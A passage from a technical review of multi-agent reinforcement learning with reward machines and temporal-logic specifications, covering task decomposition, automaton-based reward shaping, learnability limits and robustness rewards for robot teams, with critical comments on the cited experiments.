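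The condition requires the team's machine and this composition to be bisimilar, meaning that each can match every transition of the other and they always agree on whether the task is complete. Neary and colleagues proved that, under this condition, a sequence of events completes the team's task exactly when each agent's view of the sequence completes its own part. Agents 2 and 3 can finish their parts before agent 1, so the paper's further claim that every agent's machine returns 0 when the sequence does not complete the team's task is too strong.

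### When every part succeeds and the team fails

Corazza and colleagues give an example that fails the check. During a flood, agent 1 has to close a pipe and unlock a door, in either order. Agent 2 has to go through the door and start a generator, but starting it before the pipe is closed is unsafe, and the team can then no longer succeed. Agent 2 cannot observe the pipe. Suppose the agents unlock the door, start the generator and then close the pipe. Each agent has finished its own part and earns 1, but the team earns 0, so the split rewards are misleading even though the team's specification is correct.

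This order of events is impossible on their map, because a one-way ramp prevents agent 1 from returning to the pipe after unlocking the door. Corazza and colleagues let an expert write facts like this one as temporal logic formulas, which they translate into an automaton. They then compare the team's machine with the composition only on sequences that the automaton allows. They prove that the guarantee still holds if the expert's facts are true of the environment.

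The same facts can reduce unnecessary exploration. If agent 1 unlocks the door first, it can no longer earn any reward, so the program ends the episode immediately. Over 50 runs of the generator task, separately trained agents needed about a tenth as many steps as a centralized learner.

The guarantee concerns sequences of events, but a learned policy only succeeds with some probability. Let Vᵢ be the probability that agent i's machine finishes and V the probability that the team's does. With undiscounted rewards these are also the expected returns, and Neary and colleagues prove that

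max{0, V₁ + … + V_N − (N − 1)} ≤ V ≤ min{V₁, …, V_N}.

If three agents each succeed 95% of the time, the team succeeds between 85% and 95% of the time. For ten such agents the lower bound is 50%, and for ten agents at 90% it is zero. These bounds hold only if each agent's success rate, Vᵢ, comes from the agents acting together, so a designer can't use the rates that agents reach when they train alone.

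### Training without the teammates

An agent that trains alone still needs events that only its teammates can cause, so Neary and colleagues simulate them. At each step where a shared event could be happening, as far as the agent can tell, the program triggers it with probability 0.3. For example, after Agent 1 presses the yellow button and waits, the red button activates in about three steps on average, although nobody is standing on it. An agent on the rendezvous cell likewise soon receives a signal that everyone else is there.

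The agents act together only in tests. During tests, an agent that detects a shared event checks that the other agents involved have detected it too before advancing its own reward machine, so the method still needs some communication. The real wait may be much longer than three steps, but the agent stays in place because its policy depends on its position and stage, not on how long it has waited. However, agents that practise with such reliable partners never learn to deal with a partner that fails or to arrive within a short time window.

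Neary and colleagues tested this on 10-by-10 grids, with episodes of 1,000 steps and a 2% chance of slipping to a neighbouring cell on each move. They compared projection with three other methods, running all four ten times each. The first was the centralized learner, which needed so much memory that they could run it only with two agents. In the second, each agent learned independently, with some extra memory of the team's progress. The third was a hierarchical method in which each agent learned both to choose among options such as "go to the yellow button" and to carry them out.

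| Task | Result for projection |
|---|---|
| Rendezvous, two agents | Over ten times faster than the centralized learner; slightly worse than the hierarchical method |
| Rendezvous, ten agents | Learned quickly; the independent and hierarchical learners both failed within the training budget |
| Buttons, three agents | Final policy about 20 steps shorter than the hierarchical method's |

The tenfold speedup is thus measured against a method that scales very badly, and a competitor that also divided the work into sub-tasks did slightly better on the same problem. The ten-agent result is stronger evidence for projection. Neary and colleagues suspect that, in the buttons task, their restrictions on the hierarchical method's options removed some of its best behaviour.

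### Where the speed comes from

Neary and colleagues say that separate training lets agents receive reward more often, which helps when rewards are sparse. But each agent's reward is still sparse, because it gets nothing until it finishes its entire part. In *Learning Symbolic Task Decompositions for Multi-Agent Teams*, Shah, Lauffer and colleagues (2025) included a baseline that gave every agent the team's undivided machine. Although this machine tracked the team's progress, the agents learned inefficiently and consistently earned the least reward, which the researchers attribute to the sparsity of the team's reward. The shared reward also credited agents that had stood still.

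Splitting the machine makes each agent's task shorter. Agents 2 and 3 no longer have to wait for agent 1 to find the goal before they learn that pressing the red button was useful. The separate tables also let them keep what they have learned about one stage while exploring another.

Simulated teammates probably matter even more in the rendezvous. By the same calculation as for the agents at the switch, ten untrained agents on 100 cells would meet by chance at a given step with probability 1 in 10²⁰. An agent training alone has to be there itself, with probability 1/100, and receive the signal, with probability 0.3, so it completes the meeting about once in 333 steps, regardless of team size. The reward no longer depends on all the agents meeting by chance, but only because the designer has specified which events the teammates will eventually cause. The method works well when each agent can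 go to its place and wait.

### Agents that get in each other's way

Separate training also requires independent dynamics, meaning that no agent's movement depends on where the others are or what they do:

p(s′ | s, a) = Π pᵢ(sᵢ′ | sᵢ, aᵢ).

This rules out collisions, narrow corridors and pushing, so it excludes most physical robot teams unless the designer includes every such interaction in the machine. In Shah and colleagues' example, three robots repair communication stations. Two of them must first meet at headquarters, and then the team must visit a red and a yellow station. Both stations are in a hazardous region that only one robot can enter at a time. A robot that has completed its part at the yellow station has no reason to leave, and while it stays there, no teammate can reach the red station.

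Shah and colleagues train the robots together instead. Each robot observes the state of the team's machine as well as its own and receives a small reward when the team finishes, so it can learn to move out of the way. Without the information about the team's task, the robots largely failed at the repairs, and learning was slower and less stable in a cramped kitchen from the cooking game Overcooked, where two agents have to get around each other. Training together brings back the non-stationarity that separate training avoided. *Decentralized graph-based multi-agent reinforcement learning using reward machines* takes an intermediate approach, giving each agent its own machine and allowing only neighbouring agents to affect one another's movement.

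Projection also helps less when agents are closely coupled, because their individual machines can be nearly as large as the team's. Zheng and Yu (2024) illustrate this in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with a Hierarchy of Reward Machines* with three agents who must all get through a door. The door is open only while agents are pressing two of four buttons, some of which are on the far side, so the agents must take turns holding it open. A single machine for this task has 32 states and 24 paths to the end.

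Zheng and Yu replace it with three levels of small machines. Each machine at the lowest level covers one agent reaching one button or the other room. Each machine at the middle level covers a complete solution, such as "i and j hold buttons a and b while k goes through, then k presses c so that j can follow, and finally j presses d for i". The top machine is complete when the agents finish any of these solutions. At each of the upper two levels, a learned policy chooses which sub-tasks to attempt and which agents to assign to them. The agents can therefore swap roles during a run, whereas projection fixes the roles in advance.

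Over ten runs, the hierarchy learned to get all three agents through the door, and none of the three competing methods did. The hierarchy also did best in a Minecraft-like task where agents had to pick up objects simultaneously, and in a task where two, three or five agents had to reach landmarks. Projection eventually did well on the landmark task, but its results were unstable, which Zheng and Yu attribute to agents arriving at the same time.

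The paper describes all the methods as having the same prior knowledge, but this is doubtful in the door task. The designer had written out the middle-level solutions for the hierarchy, while the competing methods had only the basic events of pressing buttons and reaching the room. The hierarchy had to learn how to move and which agent should take which role, but not how to solve the puzzle.

### Choosing the parts automatically

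Neary and colleagues leave the choice of each agent's events to the designer. If the check fails, they suggest letting the agents observe more events and trying again. A later method, ATAD, automates the search. It generates the valid divisions and scores them, favouring those that give each agent few events and all agents about the same number. It chooses before training, so it cannot account for which agent is closest to which button. Many divisions also tie for the best score.

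Shah and colleagues' method, LOTaD, learns which division is best. It takes ten high-scoring candidates from ATAD's procedure and chooses one for each episode, favouring those that have recently earned high rewards while still trying the others. All agents share a neural network that receives the current division as an input, so an agent that learns to reach headquarters under one division can use this skill under another. Averaged over five training runs, LOTaD did better than ATAD and the undivided machine in all five environments. However, the published curves show its best candidate at each point, and taking the best of ten noisy results somewhat overstates a method's performance. Further tests showed that using too few candidates can exclude the good divisions, while using too many leaves too little training for each.

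Klukas and Neary (November 2026) removed the search for event sets in *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*. They argue that projection is too coarse because an agent must observe either every occurrence of an event or none. In their example, a chess king, knight and rook move through a maze by pressing plates that open gates. On one route, the team has to press the yellow plate twice. Only the knight can reach it the first time, by jumping over a wall, and the rook presses it the second time while the knight holds down a blue plate. The rook doesn't need to track the first press, but under projection it would have to track both.

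Klukas and Neary treat each occurrence as a separate event, labelled by the stage at which it happens. For each event they build a machine with three states: the event may be needed later, it is possible now, or it can no longer be needed. For the green press in the buttons task, the machine is in the first state at u_I, in the second at u₁ and in the third from u₂ on, so it only has to track the yellow and green presses. They prove that these machines, run in parallel, reproduce the team's machine if the team's machine is deterministic and has a single end state that the team can reach from every other state.

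The program must still decide which agent does what. It estimates each agent's success rate on the sub-tasks that agent has tried, assigns the sub-tasks so that the team can reach a required overall success rate with as little further improvement as possible, trains the weakest policies, and repeats the process. In the maze, it first chose a route on which the king had to press the yellow plate early. The king managed this in 1% of trials and reached the throne only 55% of the time. The program switched to a different route and reassigned several plates, and after 2.75 million training steps every sub-task on the new route had an estimated success rate of at least 98%. These estimates are averages over trial runs, so they do not guarantee the same rate from the worst starting position.

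The assumption about dynamics is also weaker here. Agents may affect one another while they work, but each must be able to idle without disturbing the others, and the team carries out only one sub-task at a time. Klukas and Neary report final success rates of 100% in three benchmarks, including the buttons task, over five training runs each. In a small timing test, the training loops of LOTaD, ATAD and the undivided machine took 7 to 11 times as long as this method's. Because agents take turns instead of working in parallel, they took somewhat longer to complete the task in some environments.

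### Machines built from plans

All these methods start from a hand-written team machine. *Learning Reward Machines in Cooperative Multi-Agent Tasks* (2023) instead learns the agents' machines from experience, and *RM-VLM* (2026) produces machines from natural-language descriptions.

A planner can also compute the machine. In *Synthesising Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues start from a simplified model of the environment and a goal in alternating-time temporal logic, which can express what a group of agents can bring about. Their program finds a joint plan, converts it into a team machine and splits this into individual machines. In their benchmarks, the resulting machines did at least as well as those from earlier work. The designer no longer writes the stages of the task but has to supply a correct model of the environment.

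A machine that follows a single plan can also require steps that the task does not. *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) studied this with a single agent in a crafting game. The agent could finish one of the tasks by collecting either gold or a gem. Getting gold required a bridge of iron or rope, and getting the gem required an axe. On one map, an agent with the gem plan finished in 60 steps and one with the rope-bridge plan in 63. An agent with the iron-bridge plan still could not finish after ten million training steps, even though its plan was a valid way to do the task.

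Varricchione and colleagues therefore build a machine that accepts every plan the model allows, including every workable order of steps. They proved that the best policy under this machine is at least as good as the best under any single plan. On the map above, an agent using it reached the gem in 60 steps. Across ten maps for each of three tasks, agents with the permissive machine earned higher final rewards but learned more slowly, especially in the task with the most plans. In the worst case, the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of actions in the model.

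## One automaton watching the whole team

Neary and colleagues split the team's machine so that agents could train alone, and their machines stop once the task is complete. But some tasks never end. A patrol has to keep returning to the same gate, and a robot that has reached its post may have to stay there. *Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (ElSayed-Aly and Feng, 2022) translates one LTL formula for the whole team into a single automaton that can handle such tasks. The automaton tracks all the agents together and determines their shared reward.

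### Accepting a run that never ends

Like a reward machine, an automaton has a finite set of states and moves between them according to the facts that hold at each step. An ordinary finite automaton accepts a trace if the automaton is in an accepting state when the trace ends. An infinite trace has no end, so a Büchi automaton accepts one if it visits accepting states infinitely often.

A two-state automaton is enough for □◇b, which means "b is true infinitely often". The automaton is in its accepting state if b was true at the latest step, and in the other state if it wasn't. It accepts a trace in which b is true at every thousandth step, and rejects one in which b is true a million times and then never again.

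The formula ◇□a, "from some point on, a is always true", is harder because no deterministic automaton that accepts a trace by visiting accepting states infinitely often can accept exactly the traces that satisfy it. Suppose such an automaton accepted all of them. Then keeping a true for long enough would always bring it to an accepting state. We could then make a false for one step and repeat the process forever. The automaton would accept this trace too, although a keeps becoming false.

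A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA) solves this by allowing a guess. It has a starting part with no accepting states and a second part that contains them all. The two parts are connected by ε-moves, which change the automaton's state without using up a step of the trace. After an ε-move, the facts determine everything. ElSayed-Aly and Feng illustrate this with (◇□a) ∨ (◇□b), whose automaton has four states:

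- q₀ is the start. The automaton can stay there under any facts, or take ε₁ to q₁ or ε₂ to q₂.
- q₁ is accepting, and the automaton stays there as long as a is true.
- q₂ is accepting, and the automaton stays there as long as b is true.
- q₃ is a trap with no way out. The automaton falls into it from q₁ or q₂ when the required fact fails.

Taking ε₁ is thus a bet that a will be true from now on.

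### From the formula to a reward

ElSayed-Aly and Feng use a software library called Owl to translate formulas. A technique called progression shows roughly how a formula becomes a set of states. After each step, a program rewrites the formula into whatever still has to come true. For "until", the rule is

prog(φ U ψ) = prog(ψ) ∨ (prog(φ) ∧ (φ U ψ)),

where prog replaces each basic fact by its truth value at the current step. Take ◇(a ∧ ◇b), "reach a, then b". It stays as it is until a is true, then becomes ◇b, and finally becomes "true". These three formulas are the states of an automaton. With ◇□a, however, rewriting returns ◇□a at every step, which is why this kind of formula needs a guess as well.

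The program then combines the automaton with the environment to form a product whose states are pairs (s, q) of an environment state and an automaton state. In the paper's example, a holds in s₀ and b holds in s₁, and an action leads from s₀ to s₁ with probability 0.9. The ε-moves become extra actions that change q but not s. An agent that takes ε₂ in s₀ bets on b where only a holds, and it ends up in the trap. The same bet can succeed in s₁, and the agent can learn by trial and error where to make it. As with reward machines, standard learning algorithms apply to these pairs.

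The reward rule comes from a 2020 paper by Alper Kamil Bozkurt and colleagues. In an accepting state the agent receives 1 − γ_B, and everything later counts for γ_B as much. In any other state it receives 0, and the discount is γ, which is closer to 1. An agent that stays in accepting states forever earns

(1 − γ_B)(1 + γ_B + γ_B² + …) = 1,

and an agent in the trap earns 0, so the return approximates the probability of satisfying the formula. ElSayed-Aly and Feng add a large negative reward for entering the trap.

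The approximation can be poor. They set γ = 0.999 and γ_B = 0.99. Suppose one policy returns to an accepting state every ten steps, without fail. It satisfies □◇b with certainty, but its return is only

(1 − γ_B) / (1 − γ_B γ⁹) ≈ 0.53.

Another policy has a 60% chance of reaching a place where b is always true and otherwise fails for good. Its return is nearly 0.60, so a learner would prefer it. Raising γ to 0.99999 increases the reliable policy's return to 0.99, and the learner would then prefer that policy. The rule therefore preserves the original optimum, the policy most likely to satisfy the formula, only when the discounts are close enough to 1. How close they must be depends on the environment's transition probabilities, which the designer usually doesn't know.

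### What each agent sees

ElSayed-Aly and Feng call their method semi-centralized. Each agent chooses its action from its own state and the automaton's state q. The program carries out the moves, combines the facts that all the agents triggered, and updates q. It then sends every agent the new q and the same reward. The agents can divide the work as they like, because the formula doesn't have to specify who does what.

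An agent that tracks only its own cell and the automaton state has a much smaller state space than the full product. With three agents on 25 cells and a five-state automaton, the product has 25³ × 5 = 78,125 joint states, while each agent tracks 25 × 5 = 125. If each agent has five moves, a table for the joint policy has 78,125 × 5³ entries, or nearly ten million, while each agent's own table has 625, plus a few for ε-moves.

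The drawback is that an agent can't see where its teammates are. Suppose agent 1 is eight steps from a flag and agent 2 is two steps away. A joint policy would send agent 2. With separate views, neither agent can compare the distances, so both may go, or they may settle on fixed roles that suit some situations badly. Similarly, an agent waiting on a button can't tell whether its partner is one step from the other button or at the far end of the map. Teammates' actions also change q, so the probability that q changes shifts as they learn, which brings back non-stationarity. ElSayed-Aly and Feng argue that the agents' pairs, taken together, are equivalent to the full product. This is true of the states, but each policy still takes only one pair as input.

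ElSayed-Aly and Feng first tried giving each agent its own automaton. This failed because an agent could wait for its partner to press a button and then go straight to its goal, without pressing the button that the partner needed. A shared automaton avoids this problem, but agents can choose different ε-moves at the same step. When they do, the program takes the choice of whichever agent comes first in a fixed order. ElSayed-Aly and Feng regard these conflicts as one of the method's main limitations, since they become more likely in larger teams. They also assume, as Neary and colleagues did, that agents don't affect one another's movement.

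### Three tasks on a grid

In the main experiment, two agents must press buttons a and b at the same time and then go to goals g₁ and g₂. The grid doesn't stop them from going to their goals early, so only the formula imposes the order. It simplifies to

(¬g₁ U (a ∧ b)) ∧ (¬g₂ U (a ∧ b)) ∧ ◇□g₁ ∧ ◇□g₂.

The other tasks are to collect two flags before going to the goals, and to meet on two adjacent cells before going to the goals. A move goes to a random neighbouring cell 20% of the time. An agent that reaches a goal stays there for the rest of the episode.

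ElSayed-Aly and Feng trained agents with independent Q-learning, using either the automaton's reward or, as a baseline, a hand-written one. The hand-written reward gave 10 for reaching a goal and 2 for the earlier stage, such as pressing both buttons together. On the buttons task, agents learned more reliably with the automaton's reward. On the flag task, the agents with the automaton converged, while the baseline didn't, even with extra training. Both methods converged on the meeting task with large fluctuations, but the average was higher with the automaton.

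These comparisons are somewhat biased in favour of the automaton. The baseline's agents had no automaton state q showing which stage was complete, so the gap may be due to memory as much as to the reward. A baseline with the hand-written reward and the same q would have separated the two effects. ElSayed-Aly and Feng also scaled each method's returns separately, from 0 for its lowest to 1 for its highest, and didn't report how often the agents completed the tasks. The method failed when they tried it with a different algorithm in a foraging game, which they attribute to their implementation.

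The most interesting result concerns the wording of the formula. The automaton for the formula above has only one accepting transition, which leaves the reward about as sparse as the task. (Their program pays on accepting transitions rather than states.) They also tried

◇((a ∧ b) ∧ ◯◇((g₁ ∨ ◯◇g₁) ∧ (g₂ ∨ ◯◇g₂))).

g₁ ∨ ◯◇g₁ is a longer way of writing ◇g₁. On this grid, where an agent that goes to its goal early can never press its button, the two formulas allow the same successful runs. But the longer wording produces five accepting transitions, some of which reward partial progress, and the agents learned better with it. A designer who considers only what a formula means can therefore accidentally choose one that gives a poor reward.

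### Why discounting and "eventually" disagree

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that no translation can make the discounts irrelevant, even for a formula as simple as ◇b. For some environments, no single discounted reward machine gives the right optimal policy under all possible transition probabilities. Their proof covers any reward that depends on the history of the run.

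*Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a later tutorial by the same researchers, gives a short example. An agent has two options. The fast one reaches the goal at once with probability 1/2 and otherwise leaves the agent stuck forever. The slow one leads to a waiting state, from which the agent reaches the goal with some small probability p at each step. The slow option is better under ◇goal because it succeeds with probability 1. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step at the goal. With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.001, the fast option is worth 49.5 and the slow one only 8.9, because the average wait is about a thousand steps. With γ = 0.9999 the slow option is worth more, but a smaller p would reverse the order again, so the designer would have to know p to choose γ.

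An alternative is to drop discounting and maximize the average reward per step over an infinite run. Alur and colleagues show that this works for reaching a goal and for staying safe, but not for □◇b. Suppose a machine gives a reward of 1 whenever b is true. A patrol that passes the gate every thousandth step satisfies the formula with certainty and averages 0.001. A gamble with a 90% chance that b is always true and a 10% chance that it never is has a higher average, 0.9. Any finite-state machine whose only input is the facts will give too little reward to a patrol that passes the gate rarely enough. Alur and colleagues left open whether a machine built for one particular environment could do better.

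### Why no amount of practice is enough

An algorithm might also work with the formula directly, without converting it to a reward. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) examines which formulas an agent can learn to satisfy with a guarantee. It uses the PAC ("probably approximately correct") standard, which requires the algorithm to find a policy within any chosen tolerance of the best one, with probability at least 1 − δ for any permitted failure rate δ. The number of steps it needs may depend on the tolerance, on δ and on the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

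They proved that an algorithm can meet this standard for an LTL formula if and only if the formula is finitary, meaning that the first H steps always settle whether it is true, for some fixed H. The formula a ∧ ◯a is finitary because two steps settle it. The formulas ◇a and □a are not, because a could first become true, or first become false, after any number of steps.

The proof uses two environments that are almost identical. An agent starts in state g and has two actions. In one environment, the first action leads to the goal with probability p and the second leads to a dead end with probability p. In the other environment, the actions are swapped. Both actions otherwise leave the agent in g. Until it has seen at least one exit from g, the agent can only guess which environment it is in, and a policy that does well in one does badly in the other. After N steps it has still seen no exit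 with probability at least (1 − p)ᴺ, so the algorithm needs

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, this is 16 steps at p = 0.1, about 1,600 at p = 0.001 and 1.6 million at p = 0.000001. The environment has three states and two actions in every case, so no step limit based only on its size is enough. Yang and colleagues show that a similar pair of environments exists for every formula that isn't finitary.

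They also ran several existing algorithms on the example, including the one by Bozkurt and colleagues. As p fell from 0.1 to 0.001, the number of steps needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply. Both papers study single agents, but their results extend to teams, because a team's other members may have no influence on the outcome.

Neither result applies to tasks with a fixed time limit. "Both agents stand on the switch within 40 steps" is finitary, and so is any formula that a program evaluates on episodes of fixed length. Jothimurugan and colleagues give a reward with the right optimum for all such tasks. The team receives 1 after the time limit of H steps if the run satisfied the formula, and 0 otherwise. This is the sparse reward that shaping was meant to improve on. Giving the 1 as soon as the team finishes brings back the preference for speed. At γ = 0.9, a 60% chance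 of finishing after two steps has a discounted value of 0.49, higher than the 0.35 for certain success after ten steps.

Guarantees are also possible for unlimited tasks if the designer knows something about the environment, such as a lower bound on its nonzero transition probabilities. In the example with two environments, a lower bound on p would let the agent work out how long to keep trying. The theorems show that nobody can promise success in advance from the formula and the size of the environment alone. Learning can still succeed in a particular environment, as it did for ElSayed-Aly and Feng's agents.

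### Paying for progress

The exact reward is sparse, so several methods also reward progress through the automaton. A simple version counts the transitions left to an accepting state, which can mislead because it ignores how hard each transition is. Suppose a team can finish by triggering a twice or b twice, but a second b is almost impossible in its environment. The count rates both routes equally because each is two transitions long.

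In *Multi-Agent Tree Search with Dynamic Reward Shaping* (2022), Velasquez, Bissey and colleagues instead learn the value of each automaton transition from experience, as the fraction of its past occurrences that were in successful episodes. This value changes during training. The method extends their single-agent one from *Dynamic Automaton-Guided Reward Shaping for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021). Before each real move, a program simulates possible continuations for all the players, which requires a model of the environment. At each simulated turn, it picks the action with the highest Q + U + R, where Q is the action's estimated value, U is a bonus for rarely tried actions, and R is based on the most valuable automaton transition it can find ahead, allowing for the probability of reaching it.

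They tested this in two games between teams. In one, two infiltrators must fetch a key and open a treasure chest before two guards spot them. After two million moves of training, infiltrators with shaping had earned 69% more reward than infiltrators without it, and guards 62% more. When moves sometimes went astray, the gains were 72% for infiltrators and 154% for guards. The infiltrators also learned to split up, one fetching the key while the other headed for the chest. In the other game, two gladiators faced a single opponent, and the gains ranged from 13% to 64%.

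Velasquez and colleagues don't prove that their shaping preserves the optimum. They never add it to the real reward, and they train the neural networks that estimate Q on actual wins. But the shaping term R, unlike U, doesn't shrink as the search repeats an action, so a misleading R can bias the search however long it runs.

In *Guiding Multi-agent Multi-task Reinforcement Learning by a Hierarchical Framework*, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2024) train two agents on ten crafting tasks in a Minecraft-like world. They use progression to track what remains of each formula. The reward is 1 when nothing remains and −1 otherwise. A run of −1s gives an agent no more guidance about where to go than a run of zeros, although they point out that the reward is never zero. Each agent has a high-level controller that picks a subgoal, such as getting wood, and a low-level controller that carries it out.

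To encourage cooperation, Liu and colleagues add V_min − γV_max to the reward, where V_min and V_max are the lowest and highest evaluations of the agents' latest actions. With γ = 0.9, evaluations of 1 and 0.5 give −0.4, while two evaluations of 1 give +0.1. The added term resembles the potential-based formula, but it compares different agents at one moment instead of one potential at successive moments, so its values don't cancel over a run and the theorem about potentials doesn't apply. Liu and colleagues prove that progression preserves the optimal joint policy, but their proof doesn't cover the added term.

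The table shows average rewards on random maps and on maps chosen to make cooperation difficult. Completing a task counts as 1 and failing it as −1, so 10 is a perfect score.

| Tasks | Full method | Without the added term | Without LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtasks in a fixed order | 3.81 / 3.11 | 3.20 / 2.37 | 0.91 / −3.19 |
| Subtasks in a flexible order | 4.71 / 4.11 | 3.39 / 2.89 | 0.91 / −2.49 |
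| Flexible order, in shelter by night | 0.51 / 0.35 | 0.29 / −0.20 | −0.58 / −0.83 |

The added term helped in every case, but the smaller differences may be noise because there were only three runs per map. Two competing methods that also used LTL but had no hierarchy averaged about −8 on the fixed-order tasks with random maps. So most of the advantage over them must come from something other than the added term, probably the two-level controllers.

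In *Logic-based Task Representation and Reward Shaping in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Doshi (2025) returns to a fully central learner and shortens its search with options, which are ready-made behaviours lasting several steps, such as "go to the goal". In tests with two robots, options increased training time from 131 to 156 seconds on a 3-by-3 grid but reduced it from 495 to 294 seconds on a 12-by-12 grid, where the robots have 20,736 joint positions. Doshi also credits reward shaping with much faster convergence, but the reported runs don't test this, since they differ only in grid size and in whether the robots had options.

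One of Doshi's example formulas mistranslates the requirement that a robot pick up an object before dropping it off. Doshi writes □(pick → drop), where pick and drop mean being in the pickup and drop-off regions. This formula requires the robot to be in the drop-off region whenever it is in the pickup region, so if the regions don't overlap, no run can satisfy the whole task. The formula ¬drop U pick expresses the intended order.

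To shape the reward, Doshi's program gives each automaton state a progress level. States share a level if the team can move between them in both directions, since progress that can be undone shouldn't count. Doshi writes that the reward should be the change in a potential based on this level, which would preserve the optimum. The experiments instead use 50 times the level itself as the reward, with no proof that this preserves the optimum. Suppose a run ends when the team completes its task by moving from level 1 to level 2. With Doshi's γ of 0.9, finishing at once earns 100, while staying at level 1 forever earns 50 / (1 − 0.9) = 500. Doshi warns that agents may stay at one level and suggests choosing a better discount factor or not discounting at all, but in this case less discounting would make staying even more attractive.

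## Robot teams rewarded for nearly satisfying a formula

An automaton records which stage of a task a team has reached, but not how close the team is to the next stage. The automaton is in the same state whether a robot is one step from a button or across the map from it. Robustness provides the missing information as a number that measures how far a run is from satisfying or violating a formula. In *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, Li, Vasile and Belta (2016) used this number to reward a single robot, and Belta's group later extended the approach to teams.

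### Scoring a single run

Li and colleagues wrote their tasks in truncated LTL, which applies to finite runs. Its basic statements are inequalities about measured quantities, such as "distance below 1", so each holds or fails by some margin. Fixed rules combine these margins into a score for the whole formula.

| Formula | Score |
|---|---|
| distance < 1 | 1 − distance |
| ¬φ | minus the score of φ |
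| φ ∧ ψ | the lower of the two scores |
| φ ∨ ψ | the higher of the two scores |
| □φ | the lowest score of φ at any step |
| ◇φ | the highest score of φ at any step |

A positive score means that the run satisfies the formula, and a negative score that it doesn't. Suppose a robot must eventually come within 1 metre of a target and always stay more than 0.5 metres from an obstacle. Over three steps, its distance to the target is 3, 1.5 and 0.4, which gives margins of −2, −0.5 and 0.6. "Eventually" takes the highest margin, so it scores 0.6. The robot's distance to the obstacle is 2, 0.7 and 1.2, which gives margins of 1.5, 0.2 and 0.7. "Always" takes the lowest margin, so it scores 0.2. The whole task scores 0.2, the lower of the two scores. If the robot had ended 1.3 metres from the target, the task would have scored −0.3, whereas a pass-or-fail reward would give this near miss the same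 value as any other failure.

### The minimum hides progress

Now suppose robots A and B must each be within 1 metre of their own targets. A is 4 metres away and B is 2 metres away, so they score −3 and −1, and the team scores −3. If B moves to 1.5 metres, its own score rises to −0.5, but the team's score stays at −3. B could also back off to 4 metres without lowering the team's score. Only A's moves can raise the team's score, so only the worst-placed robot gets a learning signal.

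Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020), in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*, call the missing property shadow-lifting. A rule for "and" has it if raising any one part's score raises the total when all the parts start with the same nonzero score. *Taming Differentiable Logics with Coq Formalisation* (2024) points out that no logic using a minimum or maximum for "and" has this property. The same problem occurs over time, since "always" depends only on the worst step of the run and "eventually" only on the best.

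### Two robots and three services

*Automata Guided Semi-Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Li and Belta, 2020) introduced the group's first method for teams, which rewarded robots for being close to leaving the current automaton state. The reward scored each sub-task by the best-placed robot able to do it, so the robots learned which of them should do each one. Each robot kept its own table and shared only the automaton state. In a test with two robots and three sites, this cut the number of table entries from 80,000 to 1,600, and the robots needed about a quarter as much experience as a central learner.

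Zhang, Liu and Belta (2022), in *Distributed Control using Reinforcement Learning with Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping*, removed the need to share the automaton state after training. Their two robots move on a 5-by-5 grid. Only robot 1 can perform service 1, and only robot 2 can perform service 2. Service 3 requires both robots to act in the same cell at the same time. Writing s₁, s₂ and s₃ for the completed services, the task is roughly

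(◇s₁ ∨ ◇s₂) ∧ ◇s₃ ∧ (¬s₃ U (s₁ ∨ s₂)).

The team must therefore complete service 1 or 2, and then service 3. Zhang and colleagues model this as a partially observable stochastic game, a Markov game in which agents see only part of the state. The state contains both robots' positions, the services just completed and the automaton state. After training, each robot observes only its own cell.

The robots can't observe the automaton state, so they need another way to remember what they have done. Zhang and colleagues give each robot a policy graph, which is a network of memory states. The robot's current memory state and observation determine the probabilities of its next action and next memory state. Each robot had ten memory states.

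The basic reward is 1 for completing the task, −1 for violating the formula beyond repair and 0 otherwise. Zhang and colleagues add two shaping terms. The robustness term measures each robot's contribution to the team's closeness to the next stage:

closeness after everyone has moved − closeness if robot i had stayed where it was.

The automaton term is J(q) − J(q′), where J is the weighted number of transitions left to the end of the task. It is needed because the robustness term rewards leaving a stage in any direction. For example, if both robots have reached the cell for service 3, they can earn the robustness reward by walking away, which the automaton term penalizes. The automaton term is nearly potential-based, but Zhang and colleagues leave out the discount.

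The robustness term shows whose move changed the score, but it can still hide a robot's progress. For the shared service, closeness is a constant minus the farther robot's distance. With a constant of 1, suppose robot 1 moves from 4 cells away to 3 while robot 2 moves from 2 to 1. Closeness is now −2. Without robot 1's move, it would have been −3, so robot 1 earns 1. Robot 2 earns nothing because closeness would have been −2 even without its move.

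The term can also reward a loop. Suppose both robots are 4 cells away and step closer together. Closeness rises to −2, and it would have been −3 if either had stayed, so each earns 1. They then step back together. Closeness falls to −3, but it would have done so even if either had stayed, so each robot's contribution is −3 − (−3) = 0. Each robot earns 1 every second step without making progress. With Zhang and colleagues' discount factor of 0.995, each robot earns about 22 over 50 steps of this loop. Walking straight to the cell earns about 4, plus 1 for completing the task.

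Zhang and colleagues trained the robots 500 times with each reward, for 10,000 episodes each time, and counted how often the robots learned the optimal policies.

| Reward | Learned the optimal policies |
|---|---|
| Basic reward only | 70.2% |
| With the robustness term | 68.4% |
| With both terms | 83.0% |
| With both terms, but no memory | 0% |

The robustness term alone didn't help, and the slightly lower rate with it could be due to chance. Adding the automaton term raised the rate by almost 15 points. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the automaton term alone, so it may account for all of the improvement. They also report faster and steadier learning with shaping, but their learning curves include only the runs that succeeded.

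In most of the failures that Zhang and colleagues inspected, the robots completed service 1 or 2 and then wandered among nearby cells without reaching service 3. The researchers suspect that the learning algorithm took too large steps. Robots exploiting the loop above would behave in much the same way, and there isn't enough information in the published results to tell which explanation is right.

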